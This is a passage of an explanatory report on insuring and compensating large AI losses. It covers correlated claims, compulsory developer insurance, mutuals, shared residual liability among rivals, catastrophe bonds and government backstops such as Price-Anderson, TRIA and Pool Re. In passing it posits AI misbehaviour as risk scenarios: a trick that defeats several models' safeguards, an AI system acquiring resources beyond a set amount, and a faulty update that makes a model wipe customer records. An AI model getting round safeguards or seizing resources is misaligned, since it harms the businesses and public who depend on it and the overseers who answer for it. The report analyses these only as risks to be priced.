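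Insurers usually diversify by selling to many industries and countries. That would give little protection if a retailer, an accountant and a clinic all used the same model. Customers might not have told their insurers which model they use.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects $100 million in claims a year and charges each business $15,000, or $150 million in all.

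If the claims are independent, about 100 businesses will claim each year. The number will almost always lie between 70 and 130, so the premiums are enough. A year with more than 150 claims would be extraordinarily rare.

Now suppose that every claim comes from the same defect, which has a 1% chance of appearing each year. Nobody claims in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year all 10,000 businesses claim and the insurer owes $10 billion, about 67 years of premiums. The average is still $100 million a year, but the pool now carries the same risk as a single customer with a $10 billion policy. Doubling the number of customers would double the loss without making it any less likely.

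Real claims would fall between these extremes, because businesses use different models and check their output with different care. Statisticians measure the link between claims with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. A pool of n similar customers then has the same relative risk as a smaller number of independent ones:

**n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

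The table's last column gives the standard deviation of the insurer's yearly claims, a measure of how much they typically differ from the $100 million average.

| Correlation | Equivalent number of independent customers | Standard deviation of yearly claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $10 million |
| 0.01 | 99 | $100 million |
| 0.1 | 10 | $315 million |
| 1 | 1 | $995 million |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a few years of claims, leaves the insurer with about 1% of the diversification it expected.

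The AI market is concentrated enough to make this a practical concern. If the three companies behind more than 80% of deployments had equal shares, about 2,700 of the 10,000 businesses would use each company's models. A defect in one company's models that caused a $1 million claim at each of them would cost the insurer $2.7 billion, or 18 years of premiums.

Losses can accumulate even when no model malfunctions. RAND also considers attacks that work against many AI systems at once, and AI tools that make ordinary hacking faster and more effective. A third possibility is a *legal shock*, in which a court rules that something thousands of companies have been doing with AI is unlawful. The companies might then face claims over several past years, for which their insurers had already set prices and collected premiums.

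Insurers can survive some accumulation. The cyber insurance market kept growing after the NotPetya attack, which hit many companies at once. But insurers need to keep total losses from any one cause within what they can pay. The simplest way is to refuse the shared part of the risk. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers offer affirmative AI cover but exclude accumulation risks they cannot yet insure, such as the failure of a company that supplies the underlying model.

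That advice comes from people who would benefit from a larger market. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and the co-authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper. Their advice against covering the failure of a model supplier is therefore strong evidence that conventional insurance cannot yet cover it. Romanosky is also a co-author, so the paper and the RAND report are not fully independent.

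If insurers follow the advice, a business harmed by a defective model would have to seek compensation from the developer. The developer's contract may limit its liability to a year's fees, and its own insurance may already have run out.

Because of silent cover, private insurance may pay for more AI losses than the low limits on specialist policies suggest. If 10,000 businesses each had $5 million of silent cover and one defect caused all of them to claim in full, their insurers would owe $50 billion, far more than anyone has knowingly agreed to provide for AI. If insurers failed, some of that would go unpaid. Excluding AI from the policies would make the insurers safer, because they would owe nothing, but the businesses or the people they had harmed would bear the loss.

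### The case against pessimism

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professors Abraham and Sharkey predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that several existing kinds of liability insurance already cover it without mentioning AI, and that explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance also began with a few small policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone.

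Abraham and Sharkey address their argument partly to judges, because a court that thinks a kind of harm is uninsurable might hesitate to make companies liable for it. They want courts to consider each category of AI liability separately, so that doubts about insuring one need not affect the others. Bodily injury from a chatbot's advice, for example, raises different insurance problems from copyright infringement in its training.

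They are probably right about ordinary claims. The hardware chain's $2 million loss is a kind of claim insurers handle every day, and some already sell cover for AI mistakes. The lawsuits so far do not suggest large numbers of claims against businesses that use AI. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits in a database that RAND examined, 150 concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Generative AI lawsuits grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to figures that CSIS takes from Testudo, but they started from a very low number, and Testudo has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI insurance.

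But the silent cover they rely on may shrink. If insurers widely adopt ISO's exclusion, they will remove cover for bodily injury and property damage, which Abraham and Sharkey give as an example of a manageable category. Affirmative policies could replace that cover, though perhaps not quickly. CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

Their comparison with cyber insurance is also less reassuring about catastrophes. Cyber insurers excluded or capped many of the worst losses, so an AI market that followed the same path would leave the same layer uncovered. Considering each category of harm separately also helps little when one event causes several kinds. A long power failure could injure patients, ruin factory equipment and close thousands of businesses, and insurers would have to pay for all of it from the same capital.

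Growth alone would take a long time to close the gap. The consulting firm Deloitte predicts that AI insurance could be a $4.7 billion market worldwide by 2032, according to Jia and colleagues. Even if insurers saved all of that each year and paid no claims, they would need more than ten years to accumulate $50 billion. Insurers also have capital from their other business, but they need it for hurricanes, earthquakes and car accidents too. Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right about the market as a whole, a loss on the scale of $50 billion would exceed the cover that insurers have knowingly sold.

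## Proposals to enlarge the private layers

Four proposals would make more private money available to cover the largest AI losses. A legislature could make developers buy insurance or pay one another's unpaid damages. Developers could also set up their own insurer or pay investors to take some of the risk. None of these arrangements exists for frontier AI yet.

### Compulsory insurance for developers

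*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes a special liability rule for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the technical fault, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). Because near misses count, the intrusion into Hugging Face might qualify.

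Liability for these events would be strict, so Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. It would also be exclusive, meaning victims could sue only the developer, not the cloud company that ran the model or the business that used it. The law would cap what the developer owed.

Exclusive liability makes the risk easier to insure because victims can claim against only one company. Without it, one accident could lead to claims against a developer, a cloud company and a hospital, and three insurers would each have to set aside money for it. With it, insurers could combine that money in a single large policy. But victims could then claim only from the developer, which would hurt them if the cloud company was much richer. The developer could usually still claim against the other companies, as Trout and colleagues note, but victims might wait years for that money.

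The paper recommends a cap well above what the developer could pay, but suggests that a cap much higher than $200 billion would probably not make anyone more careful. Suppose a firm with $100 billion and a $2 billion insurance policy causes $1 trillion of damage under a $200 billion cap. Victims receive $102 billion, the same as they would without the cap. The next $98 billion is unfunded, and the remaining $800 billion is unallocated because the cap leaves no one liable for it. Victims would receive less because of the cap only if the developer could pay more than $200 billion, as Alphabet might be able to.

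No insurer sells policies anywhere near that large. Trout finds that the biggest liability and property policies, for airlines and nuclear plants, are in the low billions of dollars, and that the few companies with several such policies have at most $20 billion of cover. Trout's more detailed design therefore requires cover of about $2 billion or more. The table compares this design with a weaker law that Trout warns against.

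| | Weak law | Trout's preferred law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and deployers | Only the few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude catastrophes | Insurers cannot exclude infrastructure failures or weapons of mass destruction |
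| Who can sell it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | A highly rated insurer that no single developer owns |

The last row matters because a large company can set up a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive would satisfy the weak law without bringing in outside money or scrutiny.

The hardest part is finding insurers to sell the cover. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, while the same amount of ordinary cyber insurance would typically cost $150,000 to $1.5 million. Trout expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million, and a law requiring cover that nobody sells would halt frontier development. Trout therefore proposes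 threatening insurers and developers with a *joint underwriting association*, through which regulators can make insurers share a risk that none of them wants to take alone.

Even if that worked, the policy would add little to what a rich developer could pay. $2 billion is about 1.5% of Anthropic's $131 billion in cash. The policy would make a much bigger difference to the victims of a small developer.

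The stronger case for compulsory insurance is that it could prevent harm. The developer that most underestimates a risk will tend to spend the least on precautions, and may win the race as a result. A premium makes it pay something for the risk now, whatever its managers believe. Trout was surprised to conclude that developers' inability to pay damages was not the main reason to expect carelessness, and asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. If they would not, the insurer's inspections and conditions would have to prevent the harm.

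In AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil compares this with car insurance. Nearly every American state requires drivers to insure against harming others. Because car insurers pay for crashes, they fund a testing institute and want its ratings to be accurate. An auditor hired by a developer has less reason to be strict, since it would not pay for a disaster it failed to foresee.

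Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could charge safer developers less. Trout replies that even a premium based only on size and type of business would discourage developers from releasing systems too widely. That is a good answer about safety, but it does less to solve the shortage of cover, because an insurer that cannot estimate the odds of a $2 billion claim is unlikely to offer $20 billion of cover.

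### A mutual insurer owned by AI companies

If ordinary insurers won't sell enough cover, developers could insure one another through a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, want one that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. All three work for the insurance start-up AIUC.

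The mutual would pay when a member became liable for a catastrophe. Members' contributions would fund it, along with some reinsurance. Trout and colleagues want ordinary insurers to lend their expertise but do not expect them to supply most of the money.

The model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which American nuclear operators own. NEIL requires its members to join the industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* reports that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

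NEIL is a weaker precedent for compensating victims. It mainly pays operators for damage to their own plants, while a separate company, American Nuclear Insurers, covers claims from the public. The value of a power plant limits what its owner can lose, but an AI mutual would have to pay third parties, whose losses could be far larger than anything its members owned.

Suppose five developers each contribute $2 billion, and the mutual covers up to $10 billion for any one member's catastrophe. Each member then has five times as much cover as it contributed. If each has an independent 1% chance a year of a $10 billion claim, the chance of at least one claim is 4.9%, and of two or more only 0.1%. The arrangement works well as long as claims come one at a time, although the first would empty the fund.

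But a mutual of a few similar firms concentrates risk. Developers use similar training methods and chips, and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on the others. If one such trick caused a $10 billion loss at each of the five companies, the mutual would owe $50 billion and could pay only 20 cents on the dollar. Under the formula for correlated customers, even a correlation of 0.25 would leave five members with only as much diversification as 2.5 independent ones.

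The mutual's exhaustion point is the sum of its fund, its reinsurance and whatever it can still collect from members. Without reinsurance, the mutual lets one developer's victims reach money that belonged to the other developers, but it does not add to the industry's total wealth.

Some designs place an industry pool in a lower layer. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes that the pool absorb recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, with federal reinsurance for the largest losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers pools of businesses that use AI, which would retain their members' routine losses and buy cover for larger ones. Such a pool could have thousands of members, though the paper warns that membership would be hard to define. Pools in a lower layer are easier to keep solvent because others bear the catastrophic losses.

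Rivals might also refuse to cooperate. Most American utilities had their own territories when they set up NEIL, so an operator could show its safety records to another without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Friedman (2025) points out in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that many of the largest American law firms insure one another through mutuals even though they compete fiercely. Rivalry therefore need not prevent a mutual, but a developer could probably learn much more of commercial value from inspecting a rival's unreleased model than a law firm could from reading a rival's malpractice file.

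### Making rivals pay the shortfall

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the law should require all the other frontier developers to pay the rest. This *shared residual liability* is a kind of *retrospective assessment*, a charge on every firm in an industry after one of them causes a large loss. American nuclear operators already face such a charge under the Price-Anderson Act.

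Friedman's proposal is based on the state guaranty association. When an American insurer fails, the association pays many of the customers' claims and charges the remaining insurers for the cost. Each AI developer's share of the cost would depend on how risky it was, as judged by measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

The firm from the judgment-proof problem has $100 billion and causes $1 trillion of harm, so its rivals would owe the other $900 billion. If a formula assigned three rivals 50%, 30% and 20% of the industry's remaining risk, they would owe $450 billion, $270 billion and $180 billion.

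Friedman wants the formula to reward safer firms, but computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure a developer's size. A large developer with excellent safeguards could owe more than a small reckless one. A formula that included test results or past incidents would better reward care, if anyone could measure them fairly.

This proposal could raise far more than the others. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Trout, so together they had at least $400 billion. Much of that was in data centres and other property that would be hard to sell quickly, but companies this profitable could also borrow or pay over several years.

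The exhaustion point would be the most that all the rivals together could pay, unless the law set a lower limit. Guaranty associations usually have one, which in many states is about 2% of an insurer's premiums each year, so that one failure does not cause others. At 2% of revenue, Anthropic would pay about $1.3 billion a year towards a rival's catastrophe. With no limit, a single reckless company could bankrupt every developer in the country. A legislature setting the limit would have to choose between paying victims and keeping careful firms solvent.

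The law would give developers a reason to watch one another. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices, accept outside audits and share tools for controlling their models, which they now have little reason to give away. Competition law might obstruct this cooperation, so Friedman suggests a specific exemption. Even then, a developer could do little about a rival that refused outside inspection, or about a foreign company beyond the reach of American courts.

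The usual objection is moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its rivals would pay for the losses. Friedman's best reply is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. That developer would still lose everything it had, so it would have at least as much reason to be careful as it has today.

Friedman then weakens this reply by suggesting that some developers may be worth saving, perhaps because they are close to a breakthrough in safety. Rivals might then start paying once damage reached a fixed amount, before the developer failed, and the developer might have to repay them later. This could keep useful research going, but it would in effect bail out the developer's shareholders with its competitors' money, and the developers most likely to be bailed out would know it in advance.

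The proposal also depends on ordinary liability law, because the other developers have no judgment to share unless victims can prove that the first developer was liable. Combined with strict liability, the proposal could make a whole industry pay for a large loss that would otherwise be unallocated.

### Selling the risk to investors

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that AI developers buy cover through catastrophe bonds like Jamaica's. In 2020, Alphabet used catastrophe bonds to insure against earthquakes.

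A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly *coupon*.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Because the risk is so uncertain, investors would want an extra four to six times that amount, which makes the coupon 10% to 14%. The developer would therefore pay $5 to $7 for each dollar it could expect to get back, about twice what Jamaica pays.

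For example, a $400 million bond with a 12% coupon would cost the developer $48 million a year. Suppose the bond starts to pay out when AI-related losses across the industry exceed $5 billion in a year, and pays out in full at $9 billion.

| AI-related losses in the year | Paid towards the damage | Returned to investors |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $0 | $400 million |
| $6 billion | $100 million | $300 million |
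| $8 billion | $300 million | $100 million |
| $50 billion | $400 million | $0 |

The bond would cover 0.8% of $50 billion in damage. Reti and Weil think five large developers might each spend $10 million a year, which would buy $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. They expect the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

The catastrophe bond market might not grow much. According to Trout and colleagues, these bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. One reason is that each dollar of cover requires a dollar to be set aside. An ordinary insurer can use the same dollar to back many policies, because it does not expect to pay out on all of them at once. American property and liability insurers have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital, which Trout and colleagues estimate supports $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover, or roughly $27 to $41 for each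 dollar.

The choice of trigger is also difficult. A bond that pays when a court awards damages would be accurate but could take years. One that pays after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster but might not pay for a disaster that took another form, as Jamaica's bond did not pay after Hurricane Beryl. A trigger based on total losses across the industry avoids arguments about who was responsible, but gives a careful developer less credit for its own safety. Reti and Weil suggest a mixture in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists the lack of an AI-specific measure as one reason such bonds do not yet exist.

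Reti and Weil would reward safety by adjusting each developer's coupon according to an independent safety index. The price alone would probably have little effect on safety, because $10 million is less than an hour and a half of Anthropic's revenue. The audits and public disclosures that investors would demand might do more.

The main objection is that investors know too little to set the price. Investors in the $400 million bond would collect $48 million a year. They would lose an average of $0.8 million a year if the true loss rate were 0.2%, but $80 million if it were 20%. They cannot judge from past AI catastrophes which figure is closer, and the developer knows far more about its models than they do.

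Reti and Weil reply that testers such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute already produce much of the information an index would need. They add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would be a warning that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might be, but investors also refuse to buy things they don't understand. Trout and colleagues argue more convincingly that somebody must first do the expensive work of assessing the risk, and that a bond market cannot replace that work.

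Governments could help measure AI risks. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests adapting the US federal terrorism insurance program, which dates from 2002, for this purpose. Insurers and investors can use disaster scenarios to estimate how large a loss might be and which companies would have to pay, but scenarios are much less useful for estimating how likely the loss is.

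### When the payers lose their wealth too

How much a payer can contribute after a catastrophe depends on how much money it has left. A hurricane in Jamaica does little harm to a pension fund in Toronto, so the fund can still pay what it owes on a catastrophe bond. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, could ruin the developer that caused it and reduce the wealth of its rivals, its insurers and their investors.

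| Proposal | Is the money set aside beforehand? | What could reduce it in a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Partly, since insurers' capital also supports other policies | Other AI claims and falling investments |
| Mutual | Contributions already paid are, but later ones are not | Claims from several members, or members that cannot pay more |
| Shared residual liability | No | A fall in the rivals' profits and share prices |
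| Catastrophe bonds | Yes, all of it | Very little, if the money is in safe assets |

Shared residual liability is the proposal most weakened when a catastrophe also reduces the wealth of the companies that must pay for it. Suppose four rivals have $400 billion between them and owe $300 billion for a catastrophe caused by another developer. They can pay in full if their wealth is unaffected, but if the catastrophe halves it, they can pay only $200 billion, leaving $100 billion unfunded and all four companies bankrupt.

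Rivals would not always lose money. If a careless update caused one developer's model to wipe its customers' records, those customers might take their business to other developers, who would profit. Rivals are most at risk when a disaster discredits the technology itself or leads governments to shut down every similar model. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan eventually took all its nuclear reactors out of service for a time, including those of companies uninvolved in the accident.

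Insurers have more varied sources of income, but a crash in the shares of leading AI companies would hurt even an insurer that had never sold an AI policy. Trout and colleagues report that these companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's launch in 2022. They also warn that a catastrophe with only about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a wider slowdown.

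Investors in catastrophe bonds would demand a high coupon, partly because their other holdings might lose value at the same time as the bonds. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. The money for victims would already be in the bank whatever happened to the investors, which makes the bonds the safest of the four sources, though also one of the smallest.

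The richest developers could pay for losses of around $50 billion from their own cash, so the claim that private money runs out too soon is weakest at that scale. The claim looks right for a $1 trillion loss. Only shared residual liability could raise hundreds of billions of dollars, and it relies on companies whose wealth might disappear in the same event. Collecting the money beforehand would protect it, but an industry putting $10 billion a year into safe assets would need 90 years to save the missing $900 billion, ignoring interest.

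## Government backstops promised in advance

Private money would probably not cover a trillion-dollar AI loss, so many proposals have a government cover losses above the private layers. They usually draw on schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and the American scheme for rocket launches works in a similar way. Of the four schemes below, only Britain's terrorism scheme commits public money without an upper limit. Under the American schemes, Congress would have to vote on paying for the largest losses from a nuclear accident, while policyholders would bear those from a terrorist attack and the launch company would bear those from a rocket accident.

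### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out who pays when an American nuclear plant harms the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, requires $500 million of liability insurance at each large power plant. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all large American reactors owe a retrospective assessment of up to $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. A 5% surcharge can raise it to $166 million. With about 95 reactors, the assessments could bring in $15.8 billion including the surcharge, so the insurance and assessments together would run out at about $16.3 billion.

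The Act caps liability at the same sum, so a court cannot make the plant's owner or anyone else pay more.

The Price-Anderson Act does not guarantee government money for accidents at commercial power reactors, although Trout and colleagues describe the government as a third layer above the insurers and the industry, and CSIS also places the federal government behind both. Under the Act, Congress commits to review any accident that exceeds the liability cap and to take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully and promptly. But the Act sets no money aside for this and gives victims no claim to a particular amount. Once a court finds that damage may exceed the cap, the president has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the damage and at least one compensation plan. Congress may tax reactor owners to raise the money.

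The mistake is easy to make because the government once provided a layer. In 1957, private insurers could offer only $60 million of coverage, and the government promised $500 million above that. Congress replaced that promise with the assessments in 1975, and by 1982 there were enough reactors for the industry to cover the whole amount. The government still indemnifies the Energy Department's nuclear contractors and some research reactors.

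Under the Price-Anderson Act, insurers would pay $0.5 billion towards a $50 billion nuclear accident, reactor owners would pay $15.8 billion, and the remaining $33.7 billion would depend on Congress. Congress's assurance that it would act has some legal weight, since the Supreme Court relied partly on it when upholding an earlier version of the Act's liability cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). But a later Congress would still have to vote for the money. Price-Anderson therefore falls between a backstop and an ad hoc rescue, because it fixes the procedure in advance but not the payment.

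Collecting even the industry's full share would take more than six years, because an owner does not have to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in any year. If victims needed the money sooner, the NRC would have to ask Congress to advance it.

### Terrorism in the United States

Insurers began excluding terrorism from business policies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) makes them offer the cover again and commits the government to share large losses. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out the current terms:

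1. The Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism, after consulting the attorney general and the homeland security secretary.
2. Insured losses from certified acts exceed $200 million in a calendar year.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of business insurance.
4. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%.

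For example, an insurer that collected $5 billion of premiums has a $1 billion deductible. If a certified attack costs it $6 billion, it pays $2 billion and the government pays $4 billion. If total losses are fairly small, the Treasury must recover 140% of its payment, or $5.6 billion, through surcharges on business insurance. Businesses that turned down terrorism cover pay the surcharge too.

The program caps payments for insured losses at $100 billion a year, public and private combined. Above that, the Treasury is barred from paying, and insurers that have met their deductibles owe nothing more. The secretary must tell Congress if losses are likely to exceed the cap, but no one is required to cover the excess. AI Frontiers reports that one modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused more than $240 billion of losses. Even if all of those losses were insured, policyholders would recover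 less than 42% of them.

A less obvious limit, which matters more for AI, is that the government pays much less when a loss is spread over many insurers, because each insurer has its own deductible. The businesses that TRIA covers paid $327 billion in premiums in 2025, so the deductibles for 2026 add up to about $65 billion. The table compares what the government pays when all insurers share a loss in proportion to their premiums with what it pays when the loss falls on a few insurers whose deductibles total $5 billion.

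| Insured loss | Federal payment if all insurers share the loss | Federal payment if a few insurers bear it |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $36 billion |
| $100 billion | $28 billion | $76 billion |
| $240 billion | $28 billion | $76 billion |

A bomb in one city might produce losses like those in the last column, while losses from a faulty update to a widely used AI model would look more like those in the middle column. If lawmakers copied TRIA's deductible for AI, insurers would receive no federal money for a $50 billion loss spread evenly across the industry.

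The present law also wouldn't cover most AI accidents. To be certified, an act must be violent or dangerous and committed by one or more individuals to coerce the public or the government. A terrorist attack using an AI system could qualify, and the program does apply to many cyber insurance policies. A botched update would not qualify, nor would a criminal's use of a model to extort money. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made a similar point to the Treasury about cyberattacks, most of which are probably not terrorism (FDD, 2026). It added that TRIA was designed to restore cover that insurers had withdrawn, whereas cyber insurers already sell cover and need help with accumulation risk. AI has both problems, since insurers are adding exclusions while their silent cover accumulates.

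TRIA will expire at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it. In June 2026, the House passed a bill that would extend it to 2034 and change how the secretary certifies attacks (U.S. Congress' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026)). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 on September 28. The two bills differ (Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026)), so lawmakers have to settle on one version.

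Renewal seems likely given that the Senate bill passed without objection, but Congress missed the deadline at the end of 2014 and the program lapsed briefly. Insurers had already filed terrorism exclusions with state regulators, and these took effect automatically, according to the Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*. Businesses lost their cover without notice. An AI backstop with an expiry date could fail in the same way, and insurers already have AI exclusions on file.

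### Rocket launches and Pool Re

A company that launches rockets from the United States must insure against claims from the public. The Federal Aviation Administration sets the amount for each launch, up to a legal cap of $500 million. In setting it, the agency leaves out accidents with less than a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. The government promises to pay successful claims above the insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. The launch company is responsible for anything beyond that.

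Under this promise, the government pays only if Congress has already appropriated the money or passes a compensation plan after the accident. Congress also set an expiry date. Its 2015 extension covered licences that companies applied for by September 30, 2025, so later applicants depend on a further extension.

Britain went further in 1993, after Irish Republican Army bombs in London led reinsurers to abandon terrorism cover. Insurers and the government set up a mutual reinsurer called Pool Re. Insurers pay the first part of any loss, and Pool Re pays the rest from a fund of around £7 billion and from reinsurance it buys. If that money runs out, the Treasury must supply whatever Pool Re needs to meet its claims. Pool Re pays the Treasury for this guarantee and would use later premiums to repay any money it drew. It has paid more than £600 million in claims without drawing on the guarantee.

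| Scheme | Private money first | Government's commitment | Losses above that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | $500 million of insurance, then $15.8 billion from reactor owners | To consider compensation plans | Wait for a vote in Congress |
| TRIA | Insurers' deductibles, then 20% of further losses | 80% of losses above deductibles, within a $100 billion total | Fall on policyholders |
| Rocket launches | Up to $500 million of insurance | About $4 billion, if Congress provides the money | Fall on the launch company |
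| Pool Re | Insurers' retention, Pool Re's fund and its reinsurance | Whatever Pool Re needs | None, for the claims it covers |

Pool Re covers commercial property and related losses of income for businesses whose insurers bought its reinsurance. It doesn't cover liability for people injured in an attack. The Treasury also has to certify that an event was terrorism. Since 2018 the scheme has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism, which could include an attack using AI but not an AI accident.

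An unlimited guarantee is affordable partly because losses can't exceed the value of the insured property, even if a bomb destroys much of London. Liability for an AI system has no such limit, which may be why even Trout and colleagues, who favour a backstop, do not propose an unlimited one.

### Pricing the indemnity with a survey

In 2024, Trout designed a government indemnity for AI risks that no insurer could bear. It would be mandatory for any developer training a model using more than a set amount of effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. The developer would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would take on the developer's liability for a disaster.

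Fees under existing schemes do little to reward care. When the government still indemnified power reactors, it set each plant's fee by multiplying the plant's maximum output by a fixed rate, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one with the same output. Trout wants the fee to match the risk. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts would estimate its likelihood in a yearly survey. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from a training run at 1 in 1,000, the fee would be $1 billion.

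The developers know most about their own models, so they would take part in the survey, but they would also save money by calling every risk tiny. Trout's answer is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. Leaving out a smaller part that rewards accurate predictions, the score for an answer is

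**ln(actual share of experts giving it ÷ average share the experts predicted)**

An answer scores higher the more common it is relative to the average prediction, which is calculated as a geometric average. If the average prediction is that 15% of experts will answer "1 in 1,000" and 30% do, each of them scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If only 7.5% do, each scores about −0.69.

This rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 will expect that answer to be more common than experts with other views expect. So, as far as that expert can tell, the honest answer is the one most likely to prove more common than the average prediction, provided most others also answer honestly.

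A developer could save hundreds of millions of dollars on its fee by understating the risk, so a payment for honesty would have to be huge to outweigh the saving. Trout therefore suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Developers could still agree to understate the risk together, though each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees. Heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers would make the agreement harder to keep. Most respondents would be independent experts in any case.

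The method can make experts report what they believe, but their beliefs could still be wrong. If nearly all of them underestimated the same danger, honest answers would produce fees that were too low, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check the fees against. Trout accepts that the mechanism needs more testing. A survey might still improve on a flat rate, since experts could probably judge which of two models was riskier even if they couldn't agree on the odds for either.

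The fees would help pay for safety research that developers need but would rather let someone else fund. Under *quadratic financing*, the government tops up private contributions so that a project receives

**(√a + √b + √c + …)²**

where a, b and c are the amounts each contributor gives. If one developer gives $3 million, the project gets $3 million and no public money. If three developers give $1 million each, it gets $9 million, of which $6 million is public. The formula favours research that several companies find useful, and needs protection against companies that split their donations to look like several donors.

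Fees spent this way would not build up a reserve. After a disaster the government would have to borrow or raise taxes to honour the indemnity, so victims would depend on its ability to raise the money. For a rich government that is probably good enough. Trout also includes existential risks in the fee. Nobody could pay compensation after such a disaster, so that part of the fee would serve only as a tax on creating the risk.

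### Backstops above an industry layer

Trout and colleagues propose that private insurers and AI companies bear the first layers of losses and the government cover the excess. They suggest that the government could also share summary scores from classified tests, for example of how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Insurers could use these scores, which no private tester could produce, to set premiums. The scores would be useful even if no catastrophe ever happened.

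CSIS estimates that this tower would have a private retention of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. It would have Congress design the backstop now but activate it only once a national incident database has supplied enough information to set its terms. State insurance commissioners would also identify which AI losses businesses can no longer insure.

A government guarantee can change behaviour without ever paying out. TRIA has never paid a claim, but it still shapes what insurers sell. This weakens CSIS's argument that this plan would be harmless if fears about insurance prove exaggerated, because a backstop that never triggered would cost nothing. Delay is also risky, because insurers will learn about common failures from incident data long before they learn much about the rarest ones. If Congress waits for good estimates of catastrophic losses,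 it might not get them until a catastrophe has happened.

*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also proposes a government-backed scheme modeled on Price-Anderson, for uses such as medical tools and self-driving cars. Many losses from these uses would be small enough for ordinary insurers to cover, so a public scheme is harder to justify.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors, writing in AI Frontiers, want to borrow a different part of TRIA, an annual exercise in which the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail and insurers must estimate what they would owe. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers work out how much of the loss would fall within their deductibles, how much they would share with the government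 and how much would exceed the program's limits.

A similar exercise for AI could show which insurers depended on the same model, and whether a proposed layer was close to large enough. It would be cheap, since TRIA costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter and co-authors present it as a way to measure risk. It would not compensate anyone, and Congress would have to decide separately who should bear the losses it revealed.

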